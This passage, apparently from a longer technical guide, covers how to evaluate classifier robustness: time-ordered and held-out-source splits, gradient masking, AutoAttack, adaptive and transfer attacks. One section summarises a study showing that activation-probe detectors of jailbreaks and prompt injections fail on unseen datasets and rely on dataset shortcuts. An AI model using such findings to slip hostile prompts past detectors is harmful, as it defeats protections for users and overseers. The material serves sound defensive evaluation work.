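The same study also has a result that favours random folds. Roth compared them with walk-forward testing, in which the classifier trains on the earliest records and predicts the next block, then trains on both and predicts the block after that. Walk-forward testing is at a disadvantage because the first classifiers train on very little data, so Roth ran a third version that kept the block sizes but shuffled the rows. The difference between the shuffled and time-ordered versions isolates the effect of time.

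A search of column names found 129 datasets that seemed to record time. In 23 of them, the column recorded something else, such as hours worked per week. Another 92 contained currency exchange rates, which Roth used as a control, assuming that past prices barely help predict an efficient market. That left 14 other datasets with genuine timestamps.

| Datasets | Number | Average inflation from ignoring time order |
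|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | 0.023 |
| Misleading time columns | 23 | 0.002 |
| Exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 |

Roth concludes that random folds are adequate for typical benchmark data without time structure. If the records are interchangeable, a more elaborate split that holds out whole periods or sites reduces the training data and makes the estimate noisier, and the developer learns nothing extra.

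The conclusion applies only to data without structure, which is hard to confirm for a public dataset because many publishers remove the columns that identify people or customers. Roth could test grouped splitting on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where ignoring the groups inflated AUC by 0.01. The figure for time order is also rough. The effect was positive in only 57% of the 14 datasets, and for credit-card fraud it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 records but 0.013 on all 284,000. Roth develops software for preventing leakage and has not yet released the raw results, so an independent replication would be useful.

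Industrial control systems, which run power stations, water works and factories, are a clear example of where random folds fail. Intrusion detectors monitor these systems' sensor readings and network traffic for signs of an attack. Consecutive readings are usually almost the same, and an attack lasts for an unbroken stretch of time, so random folds put parts of the same attack in both the training and test data.

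In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 earlier reviews and comparative studies, which together covered 83 datasets. They found that random splits and standard k-fold cross-validation were a recurring weakness, and that only 7 of the 18 dealt with data splitting thoroughly. They don't give their own estimate of how much random splits inflate scores, but they cite experiments in which random splits produced much higher ordinary detection scores than time-ordered ones. The difference grew as neighbouring records became more alike and as detectors used longer stretches of data. These experiments did not measure robust accuracy.

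Longer windows make overlap between training and test data more likely. Suppose a detector reads 60-second windows, with a new one starting every 10 seconds. Each window shares readings with ten others, the five before it and the five after. If windows are assigned at random to five folds, the chance that all ten land in the same fold as the window they overlap is about (1/5)¹⁰, or one in ten million, so almost every test window shares readings with a training window.

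Putting the records in time order removes most of this overlap. If the test part begins at noon, the five windows that start in the last 50 seconds before noon still contain readings from after noon, so the developer has to drop them. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend that training and test windows never overlap and that the developer compute any scaling from the training part alone. Roth's results suggest that the scaling matters much less than the overlap, although they come mostly from tables without time order. An attack in progress at noon also needs care, because splitting it lets the detector train on part of the same attack it is tested on.

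### Holding out whole datasets

Deployment data often come from a new source. Developers commonly train on several public datasets and then deploy on data that match none of them exactly. Leave-one-source-out testing imitates this by training on all sources except one, testing on the held-out source, and doing so for each source in turn. To measure robust accuracy this way, the developer adversarially trains each classifier on the remaining sources and attacks it on records from the held-out one.

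In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran such a test on detectors of malicious prompts, but without the adversarial part. Malicious prompts here include direct requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task). Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. One dataset had only 114 prompts and used the same instructions as a larger one, so Fomin merged the two and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

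Each detector is a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt is malicious. Its inputs are the language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt, taken at the end of the user's message. The probe uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. Fomin compared testing on five random folds with testing on held-out datasets, using four language models.

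| Language model | AUC with five random folds | AUC with whole datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

On Llama, an AUC of 0.996 means that the detector ranks about 4 in every 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the wrong order. At an AUC of 0.912, it ranks about 88 in every 1,000 wrongly. The detector scored 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, so an untouched test set gives no protection against this problem if it comes from the same sources as the training data.

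The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets. The Llama detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset of mixed prompts called jayavibhav, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another called safeguard. (The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples of it.) Results could also depend heavily on the choice of language model. When InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, was held out of training, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks and the detector for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

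Fomin computes the headline held-out AUCs by pooling scores from 17 separately trained detectors, so many pairs compare a malicious prompt scored by one detector with a harmless prompt scored by another. If one detector tends to give higher scores than the others, the pooled AUC falls even when each detector ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. Some of the gap may therefore come from pooling. Pooling doesn't affect the accuracy losses on individual datasets, though these depend on the alarm threshold. However, Fomin chose the layer of activations for the Gemma and Qwen detectors by their held-out accuracy, which inflates the held-out score and makes the gap look smaller.

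### How a detector can learn the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A detector that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label the email harmless without checking it for an attack. This works with random folds, because every dataset in the test fold is also in the training data, but it stops working on a dataset that was not used in training. A feature that predicts the label only because it identifies the dataset is called a dataset shortcut.

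Fomin first checked whether the activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset that a prompt came from, was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features. Most of these are zero, and each ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

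Datasets with a single label account for only part of the gap. On five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, holding out each dataset still lowered performance by 12.5 points on average.

To find the shortcuts, Fomin looked at how much the detector's weight on each feature changes when a dataset is missing. If w(j) is the weight on feature j after training on everything, and w(j, −i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the retention of the feature is

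r(j) = min over i of w(j, −i) / w(j).

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low value means the weight depends heavily on one dataset, and a negative value means the feature switches from evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature normally has a weight of 5.0. The weight stays between 4.5 and 5.2 when most of the datasets are removed one at a time, but drops to 0.15 when one particular dataset is removed. The retention is 0.15/5.0 = 0.03, even though the feature looks stable in almost every run.

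Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the count on Llama would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

Eight of the 14 on Llama did little to separate malicious from harmless prompts, and a developer could have spotted them without this analysis. The other six looked useful because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but that difference was only due to which datasets were in the collection. One of the six kept just 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

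When Fomin deleted all 14 features, the AUC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that these shortcuts cause the gap. Other features apparently contain much the same information, and the detector uses them instead. Low retention identifies features whose weights are unreliable, but Fomin doesn't claim that it explains why the detector fails.

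### Why the standard fixes did not help

Fomin tried seven existing methods for making classifiers work on new sources, six on Llama and the last one in the table on Gemma.

| Fix | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
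| Weighting prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The headline gap is in AUC and these changes are in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from each other. But none of the changes is close to the 16 to 25 points lost on four of the six datasets with official test sets. Domain-adversarial training in particular gave very different results on individual datasets, and Fomin allows that some untried setting might work.

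Removing the directions that identify the dataset is the most informative failure. It lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 points on average. The effect also varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. If the detector could separate information that identifies the dataset from information that identifies attacks, removing the first should have helped or at least done no harm, so some information apparently does both. Fomin treats this as consistent with an overlap between the two, not as proof that one causes the other.

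The paper's abstract lists "adversarial training" among the failed fixes, meaning the domain-adversarial training in the table. Fomin did not use min-max adversarial training on any of these detectors, so the study can't show whether it would widen or narrow the gap. The study also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, because the held-out prompts came from existing datasets and nobody rewrote them to get past these detectors. Fomin says that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to someone who rewrites prompts to evade it.

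Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing detectors. The datasets are public and Fomin has released the code, so others can check the main comparison fairly easily.

### Choosing a source that resembles deployment

A held-out source may be a poor stand-in for the data the classifier will meet in use. If it is too similar to the training sources, the test is too easy. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both collections of requests for harmful content. When Fomin held them out one at a time, the detector classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly. Accuracy fell to 44.6% when both were held out, because training on either one had partly prepared the detector for the other.

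Related sources need to be treated as a single group, just like related records, and so do exact duplicates. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, appeared in more than one dataset. Some harmless prompts in a held-out dataset were also in the training data, so the held-out scores are slightly too high.

A held-out source can also be too unlike deployment. If a detector will only ever see English business email, a low score on a held-out dataset of multilingual jailbreaks doesn't predict how well it will do in deployment. Such a mismatch can make the score too low or too high, as industrial intrusion detection illustrates. Of the 83 datasets that Kampourakis and colleagues catalogued, 39.8% come from physical testbeds and only 15.7% from systems in real operation. Testbeds tend to simplify background noise, maintenance and the behaviour of human operators, so a detector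 trained on some testbeds may transfer more easily to a held-out testbed than to a working plant. But transfer to the held-out testbed may be harder if it runs a different industrial process from the plant.

Fomin suggests checking the choice of sources by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. A developer who has a sample of deployment data, even unlabelled, can extend this check by training two classifiers, one to tell the held-out source from the training sources and one to tell the deployment sample from the training sources. The test is probably too easy if the held-out source is much harder to tell from the training sources than the deployment sample is, and it may be too severe if the held-out source is much easier to tell from them. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a classifier can recognise a source by a detail that is irrelevant to detecting attacks, such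 as a standard email footer.

Even well-chosen sources are few, so the developer should report the result for each one as well as the average. Fomin's 105,000 prompts give a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled Llama AUC, but that interval applies only to new prompts from the same 17 datasets. Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, which is a better guide to performance on an eighteenth. The 17 are not a random sample of all the sources a detector might encounter, so no standard formula turns this range into a confidence interval for a new dataset.

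## Testing with stronger attacks of the same type

Holding out a whole site or dataset changes the test data but not the attack. Testing with a weak attack overstates robustness, however the developer splits the data.

### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

An attack can miss alterations that its threat model allows and that would fool the classifier, so the robust accuracy it gives is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Trying alterations at random is a poor way to tighten the bound. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure. Calculating worst-case accuracy exactly is rarely possible either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that for the usual norm limits this is NP-hard even for single-layer neural networks, so no known method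 stays practical as the problem grows.

Some methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though it is often far below the true value. Occasionally it is close to the upper bound that attacks give. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a digit classifier whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Most classifiers have no useful lower bound, so their developers can rely only on attacks.

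Cross-validation uses the same attack in every fold, so it repeats any weakness in that attack. If the attack misses some kinds of alteration, every fold will overstate robustness by about the same amount. Close agreement between folds therefore doesn't show that the robustness estimate is accurate.

### How a classifier can hide its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier gives an attacker no useful gradients even though adversarial examples exist. The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) shows how this can happen. It gives the input (1, 0.5) a score of 1.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 is enough to flip the label.

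1. The classifier converts its score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.82 here. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.82) × (2, −1), or about (−0.36, 0.18). Its signs correctly direct PGD to lower the first number and raise the second.
2. Now multiply both weights by 100. The score becomes 150. Every input keeps its old label, because a score is above zero exactly when it was before.
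3. The probability now differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁶⁵. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes (0, 0).
4. PGD starting from the original input has no direction to move in. It stays put, and the developer records the input as robust.
5. Changing the input to (0.4, 1.1) still flips the label, just as it did before.

The classifier is as easy to fool as before, but PGD can no longer find the perturbations that fool it. A random start helps only if it happens to land near the decision boundary.

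Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD had little effect. Dividing the network's logits (its raw scores, one for each class) by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any predicted label. In their main tests, the network's accuracy was 81.3% on unaltered images and 79.7% under an improved PGD using the ordinary loss. Other attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Its developers had reported 43.2%, so they had evidently used a better test than plain PGD.

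Some defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens and a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the operation normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
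- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans up the input before classification. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the search covers only inputs the loop would leave unchanged.

They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. The developers of each had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on such gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. The min-max version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale), in line with its developers' claims.

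Adversarial training can still produce gradient masking by accident. It lowers the loss that one attack reaches, and a network can do this by learning gradients that point the attack in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking.

| Sign | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack fools more inputs than an iterative one | An iterative attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
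| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Some inputs survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none | A working gradient search should have found them first |
| A much larger budget barely helps the attacker | The larger set of alterations includes many more ways to fool the classifier |

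The large-budget check is easy to run on images. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time, so a measured accuracy of 40% would prove that the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues warn that the five checks may not cover every case, so passing them all doesn't prove that the attack is working.

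### AutoAttack and the RobustBench re-tests

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, the loss used in the example above. They built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
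2. Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. In its basic form, this is −(correct logit − highest wrong logit)/(highest logit − third-highest logit). For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first correct, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.5, so the masking trick above doesn't work. The suite uses a variant aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
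3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again aiming at nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. If one attack fools the classifier on the first two of four images and another fools it on the last two, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 0%. Using different attacks helps because any single attack can fail badly. On its worst model, the first of the four attacks left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. Square Attack's worst gap was 70 points, and the second attack's was 12.

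Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with fixed behaviour. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

The overestimates also affected which methods looked best. A variant of adversarial training by Wang and Zhang had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's model fell to 26.9%, while the Mądry network fell only to 44.0%. The most robust models in the comparison still used adversarial training, but using it did not guarantee that a model's reported accuracy was right.

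RobustBench turned these re-tests into a public leaderboard, with more than 120 evaluations by 2021. It excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust. It also flags that AutoAttack's result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished.

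Croce and colleagues added the flag because of one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further to 7.4%, so AutoAttack's estimate had been 11 points too high.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues argue that no evaluation is adequate without one, because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings against older defences. They also reject tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, so they keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as an encryption key.

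An evaluation can try adaptive attacks and still miss one that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences whose original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

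Later work partly contradicts that conclusion. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts and tunes them to each defence. In tests on 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or better on the other 14. This shows that software can do some of the tailoring, but not that it can invent an attack for a new kind of defence.

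### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

The studies above date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use their tools. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images and calls the suite a popular benchmark. Researchers have also used adaptive attacks beyond image classifiers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of the language-model defences they tested did far worse against adaptive attacks than their developers had reported.

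The newer alternatives mostly change how researchers combine attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one chosen by an algorithm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also drop the single fixed budget, using ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each input that fools the classifier.

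One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest successful changes to four images are 3, 6, 9 and 14 on the 0-to-255 scale, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at a budget of 8 and 25% at a budget of 10. An ensemble keeps the smallest change that any of its attacks finds for each image.

Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles by repeatedly adding the attack that gave the most improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They used 17 robust models to build the ensembles and another 13 to test them. The results with 12,000 queries at AutoAttack's usual budgets were as follows.

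| Limit on the attacker | Models on which the new ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. For ℓ∞, the most commonly used limit, AutoAttack was slightly stronger and used at most 6,691 queries on these models. The new ensembles did better in a comparison over all budgets, but AutoAttack doesn't produce a full curve, so Scionis and colleagues connected its results at about ten budgets with straight lines.

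The full curve is useful mainly because rankings depend on the budget. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. But the ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these don't faithfully test models that mask their gradients. A developer who uses the ensembles still needs a gradient-free attack.

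### Searching attack settings in parallel

A developer can try one attack with many settings instead of combining different attacks. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) did this in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, using PGD against support vector machines, which are older than neural networks and need less computation. They varied the budget, step size, number of steps and batch size, and ran the attacks in parallel on a 128-core processor. The listed values make 8 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 640 combinations.

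The step size had a correlation of 0.54 with the error the attack caused, compared with 0.18 for the attack's running time. The number of steps made little difference, which agrees with Croce and Hein's finding that it is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. These results are a good reason to try several step sizes before increasing the number of steps.

Meyers and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on successful attacks for 20 rounds. They concluded that this retraining is unsuitable for safety-critical uses of these classifiers because it reduced accuracy on unaltered records and still left the classifiers vulnerable to attack. That conclusion doesn't apply to adversarial training in general, for three reasons.

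First, they labelled every altered record "malicious", whereas min-max training keeps the correct label. The classifier therefore learned from altered copies of harmless records that inputs close to harmless ones are malicious, which would reduce its accuracy on harmless records even if the method were otherwise sound.

Second, the retraining experiment gave the attacker a very large budget of one standard deviation for every feature. For two classes of equal size, a feature's standard deviation is at least half the distance between the class averages. The attacker could therefore move an average record at least to the midpoint between the classes, where no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

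Third, most of the data were artificial, with each class drawn from a normal distribution. Meyers and colleagues also used one dataset of network intrusions and one of Twitter users. Their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. They report that the error on unaltered records rises from 0.02% to about 50%, but they also say that one type of classifier kept its accuracy, and elsewhere they assume an accuracy of 85%.

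### Adversarial examples made on other models

An adversarial example made to fool one model, the surrogate, often fools another. Transfer attacks use this to attack a model whose parameters the attacker can't see. They are also useful in testing, because masking the target's gradients doesn't stop them.

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image models on ImageNet and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. Their main transfer experiment used eight surrogates and 16 larger targets, and half the models in each group were adversarially trained. They altered 2,000 images with an attack designed to transfer well and measured how many the targets still labelled correctly.

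| Surrogate | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

A developer who tested an adversarially trained model only with examples from ordinary models would measure 48.1% accuracy, which is 35 points higher than with examples from other adversarially trained models. Even the lower figure overstates the models' robustness. When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained models, PGD reduced the accuracy of all 36 to below 13% with an ℓ∞ budget of only 5, compared with 16 in the transfer experiment.

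That budget is also the main limitation. The models had trained against changes of up to 2, so the table shows transfer at eight times the training budget, and transfer within the original threat model may differ. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models share weaknesses because they rely on similar object-level features. Their maps of which pixels influenced the models' decisions give indirect evidence for this explanation.

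Croce and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer well between robust models. But they reported strong transfer from ordinary models to robust ones and poor transfer in the other direction, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. A transfer test is therefore safest if it includes both ordinary and robust surrogates.

### An order of checks for a limited computing budget

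A developer with limited computing time can run the fastest checks first, then run each later attack only on the records that the classifier still got right under every earlier one.

1. Write down the threat model and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy.
2. Take about 200 held-out records from one fold and look for the signs of gradient masking. Compare one-step with iterative attacks, and include a very large budget.
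3. On the same records, try several step sizes and at least two losses. Choosing the best attack on test records is legitimate, because every successful alteration is a genuine failure of the classifier. It doesn't inflate the score as choosing the best model would.
4. Attack about 1,000 records with AutoAttack. For data other than images, use at least one tuned gradient attack and one gradient-free attack that respect the threat model.
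5. Add transfer attacks. The classifiers from the other folds are convenient surrogates, since the developer has already adversarially trained them.
6. Ask what might be making the attacks fail, and design an adaptive attack around the answer.
7. Run the strongest combination on every fold, recomputing the alterations for each classifier.

More attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy on a set of records but never raise it, so the developer can stop as soon as the figure is clearly too low. Suppose the minimum acceptable robust accuracy is 60% and 55% of 1,000 records survive step 4. The simple 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 58%, which is entirely below the minimum, so the developer can reject the classifier without designing an adaptive attack. If 70% survive, the developer should continue to the next step. When the computing budget runs out, the developer should report the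 lowest figure as an upper bound on robust accuracy, list the attacks, and say how much the last one lowered the figure. A large final drop suggests that further attacks would find more failures.

Scionis and colleagues apply the same logic to comparing two classifiers. If a new classifier is already less robust after 4,000 queries than the current one is after 12,000, at every budget, they reject the new one and skip the remaining queries. The comparison holds only for that ensemble of attacks, because the current classifier's measured robustness is also an upper bound that a different attack might lower.

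If the developer changes the classifier after seeing the results, the adaptive attack has to be redesigned for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the attack on the finished classifier to a model's final evaluation on its test data.

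## Testing with attack types the classifier was not trained on

Real attackers can make changes outside the threat model used in training, and stronger attacks of the same type don't test for those changes. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a photograph may rotate it, change its colours or warp it slightly, but a classifier trained on small changes to every pixel has not been trained on such photographs. To measure the effect of this threat shift, a developer attacks the same held-out records with an attack type that was absent from training.

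### A problem in which no classifier resists both attacks

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with two inputs, the best weights depended on the norm that limits the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a simple problem in which the conflict between norms is much worse. A classifier that resists small ℓ∞ changes on 95% of inputs can resist small ℓ1 changes on at most 5% of them.

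In their problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x0 equals y with probability p0 and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose p0 is 95%, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η is 0.02. These values are invented. A classifier that uses one weak feature is right only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 for positive inputs and −200 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. The sign of the sum therefore gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

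Suppose one attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.04, and another has an ℓ1 budget of 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can barely change the strong feature but can move every weak feature by 0.04 in the wrong direction, which shifts their sum by 400. The ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on the strong feature and turn +1 into −1. Using it on the weak features would shift their sum by only 2.

| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 | ℓ1 budget of 2 | Mean of the two attacks |
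|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for these two budgets, the mean of the two robust accuracies is at most one half for any classifier, so no classifier does better than the last row.

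1. Take the positive inputs and let the ℓ∞ attacker subtract 2η from every weak feature. The weak features now have the distribution of negative inputs, while the strong feature is still +1 with probability p0.
2. Take the negative inputs and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the sign of the strong feature. It is now +1 with probability p0, and the weak features still have the distribution of negative inputs.
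3. The two altered groups have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier answers "positive" equally often on both. That answer is right for one group and wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 1.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. The four accuracies therefore add up to 2 and average one half, and the best possible attacks can only lower them.

The theorem covers every classifier, even a neural network with unlimited training data, but only under specific assumptions about the data and the attacks. The weak features must be independent and have the same tiny mean, which isn't true of pixels, and the attackers' budgets must be large enough to carry out steps 1 and 2. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They offer the theorem as a possible explanation for the conflicts that appear in experiments, but it doesn't prove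 that those conflicts are unavoidable.

They prove a similar result for rotations and small shifts. The features now form a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature varies around y instead of being exactly +1 or −1. The attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all those positions and relying on the weak features elsewhere, but then it is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes. The mean error under the two attacks is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

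### How much robustness transfers on images

Experiments on photographs show a milder and less regular conflict. Tramèr and Boneh adversarially trained each CIFAR-10 network against one type of attack, then tested it against another type on 1,000 images. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ budget was 4 and the ℓ1 budget was 2,000. The spatial attack combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. Three of the figures below were calculated by subtraction from averages in the paper.

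| Trained against | Tested against | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of a network trained on the tested type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 53.4% | 71.0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 18.8% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞ | Rotations and shifts | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 71.0% |

An ordinarily trained network scored 0% under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and 5.9% under rotations and shifts. Training against ℓ1 changes gave about three quarters of the ℓ∞ robustness that training directly against ℓ∞ changes gave, but training against ℓ∞ changes gave a much smaller share of the ℓ1 robustness. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave almost no robustness to rotations and shifts, and vice versa.

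Each of these results uses only one budget per attack type, and a different choice could make transfer look better or worse. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested for this by varying the budgets in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They used 100 classes of ImageNet and five attack types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic deformations (which warp the picture smoothly) and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores. Each type had six or seven budgets, for a total of 32 attacks. They adversarially trained networks against each type over the range of budgets and tested every network against every attack.

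Networks trained against elastic deformations were less accurate under the other attacks than under elastic ones. Training with large elastic budgets (4 or more, in a range from 0.25 to 16) generally improved accuracy against elastic attacks of that size but lowered it against all four other types. This drop grew with the training budget, so a poorly matched test budget can't explain it.

Kang and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ attacks may not be the best ones to train against, although they are the most common choice. Classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks were slightly less accurate than ℓ∞-trained ones when tested with ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate under every other type. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error at all, so the accuracies are higher than a worst-case test would give and are less informative than the comparison between attack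 types.

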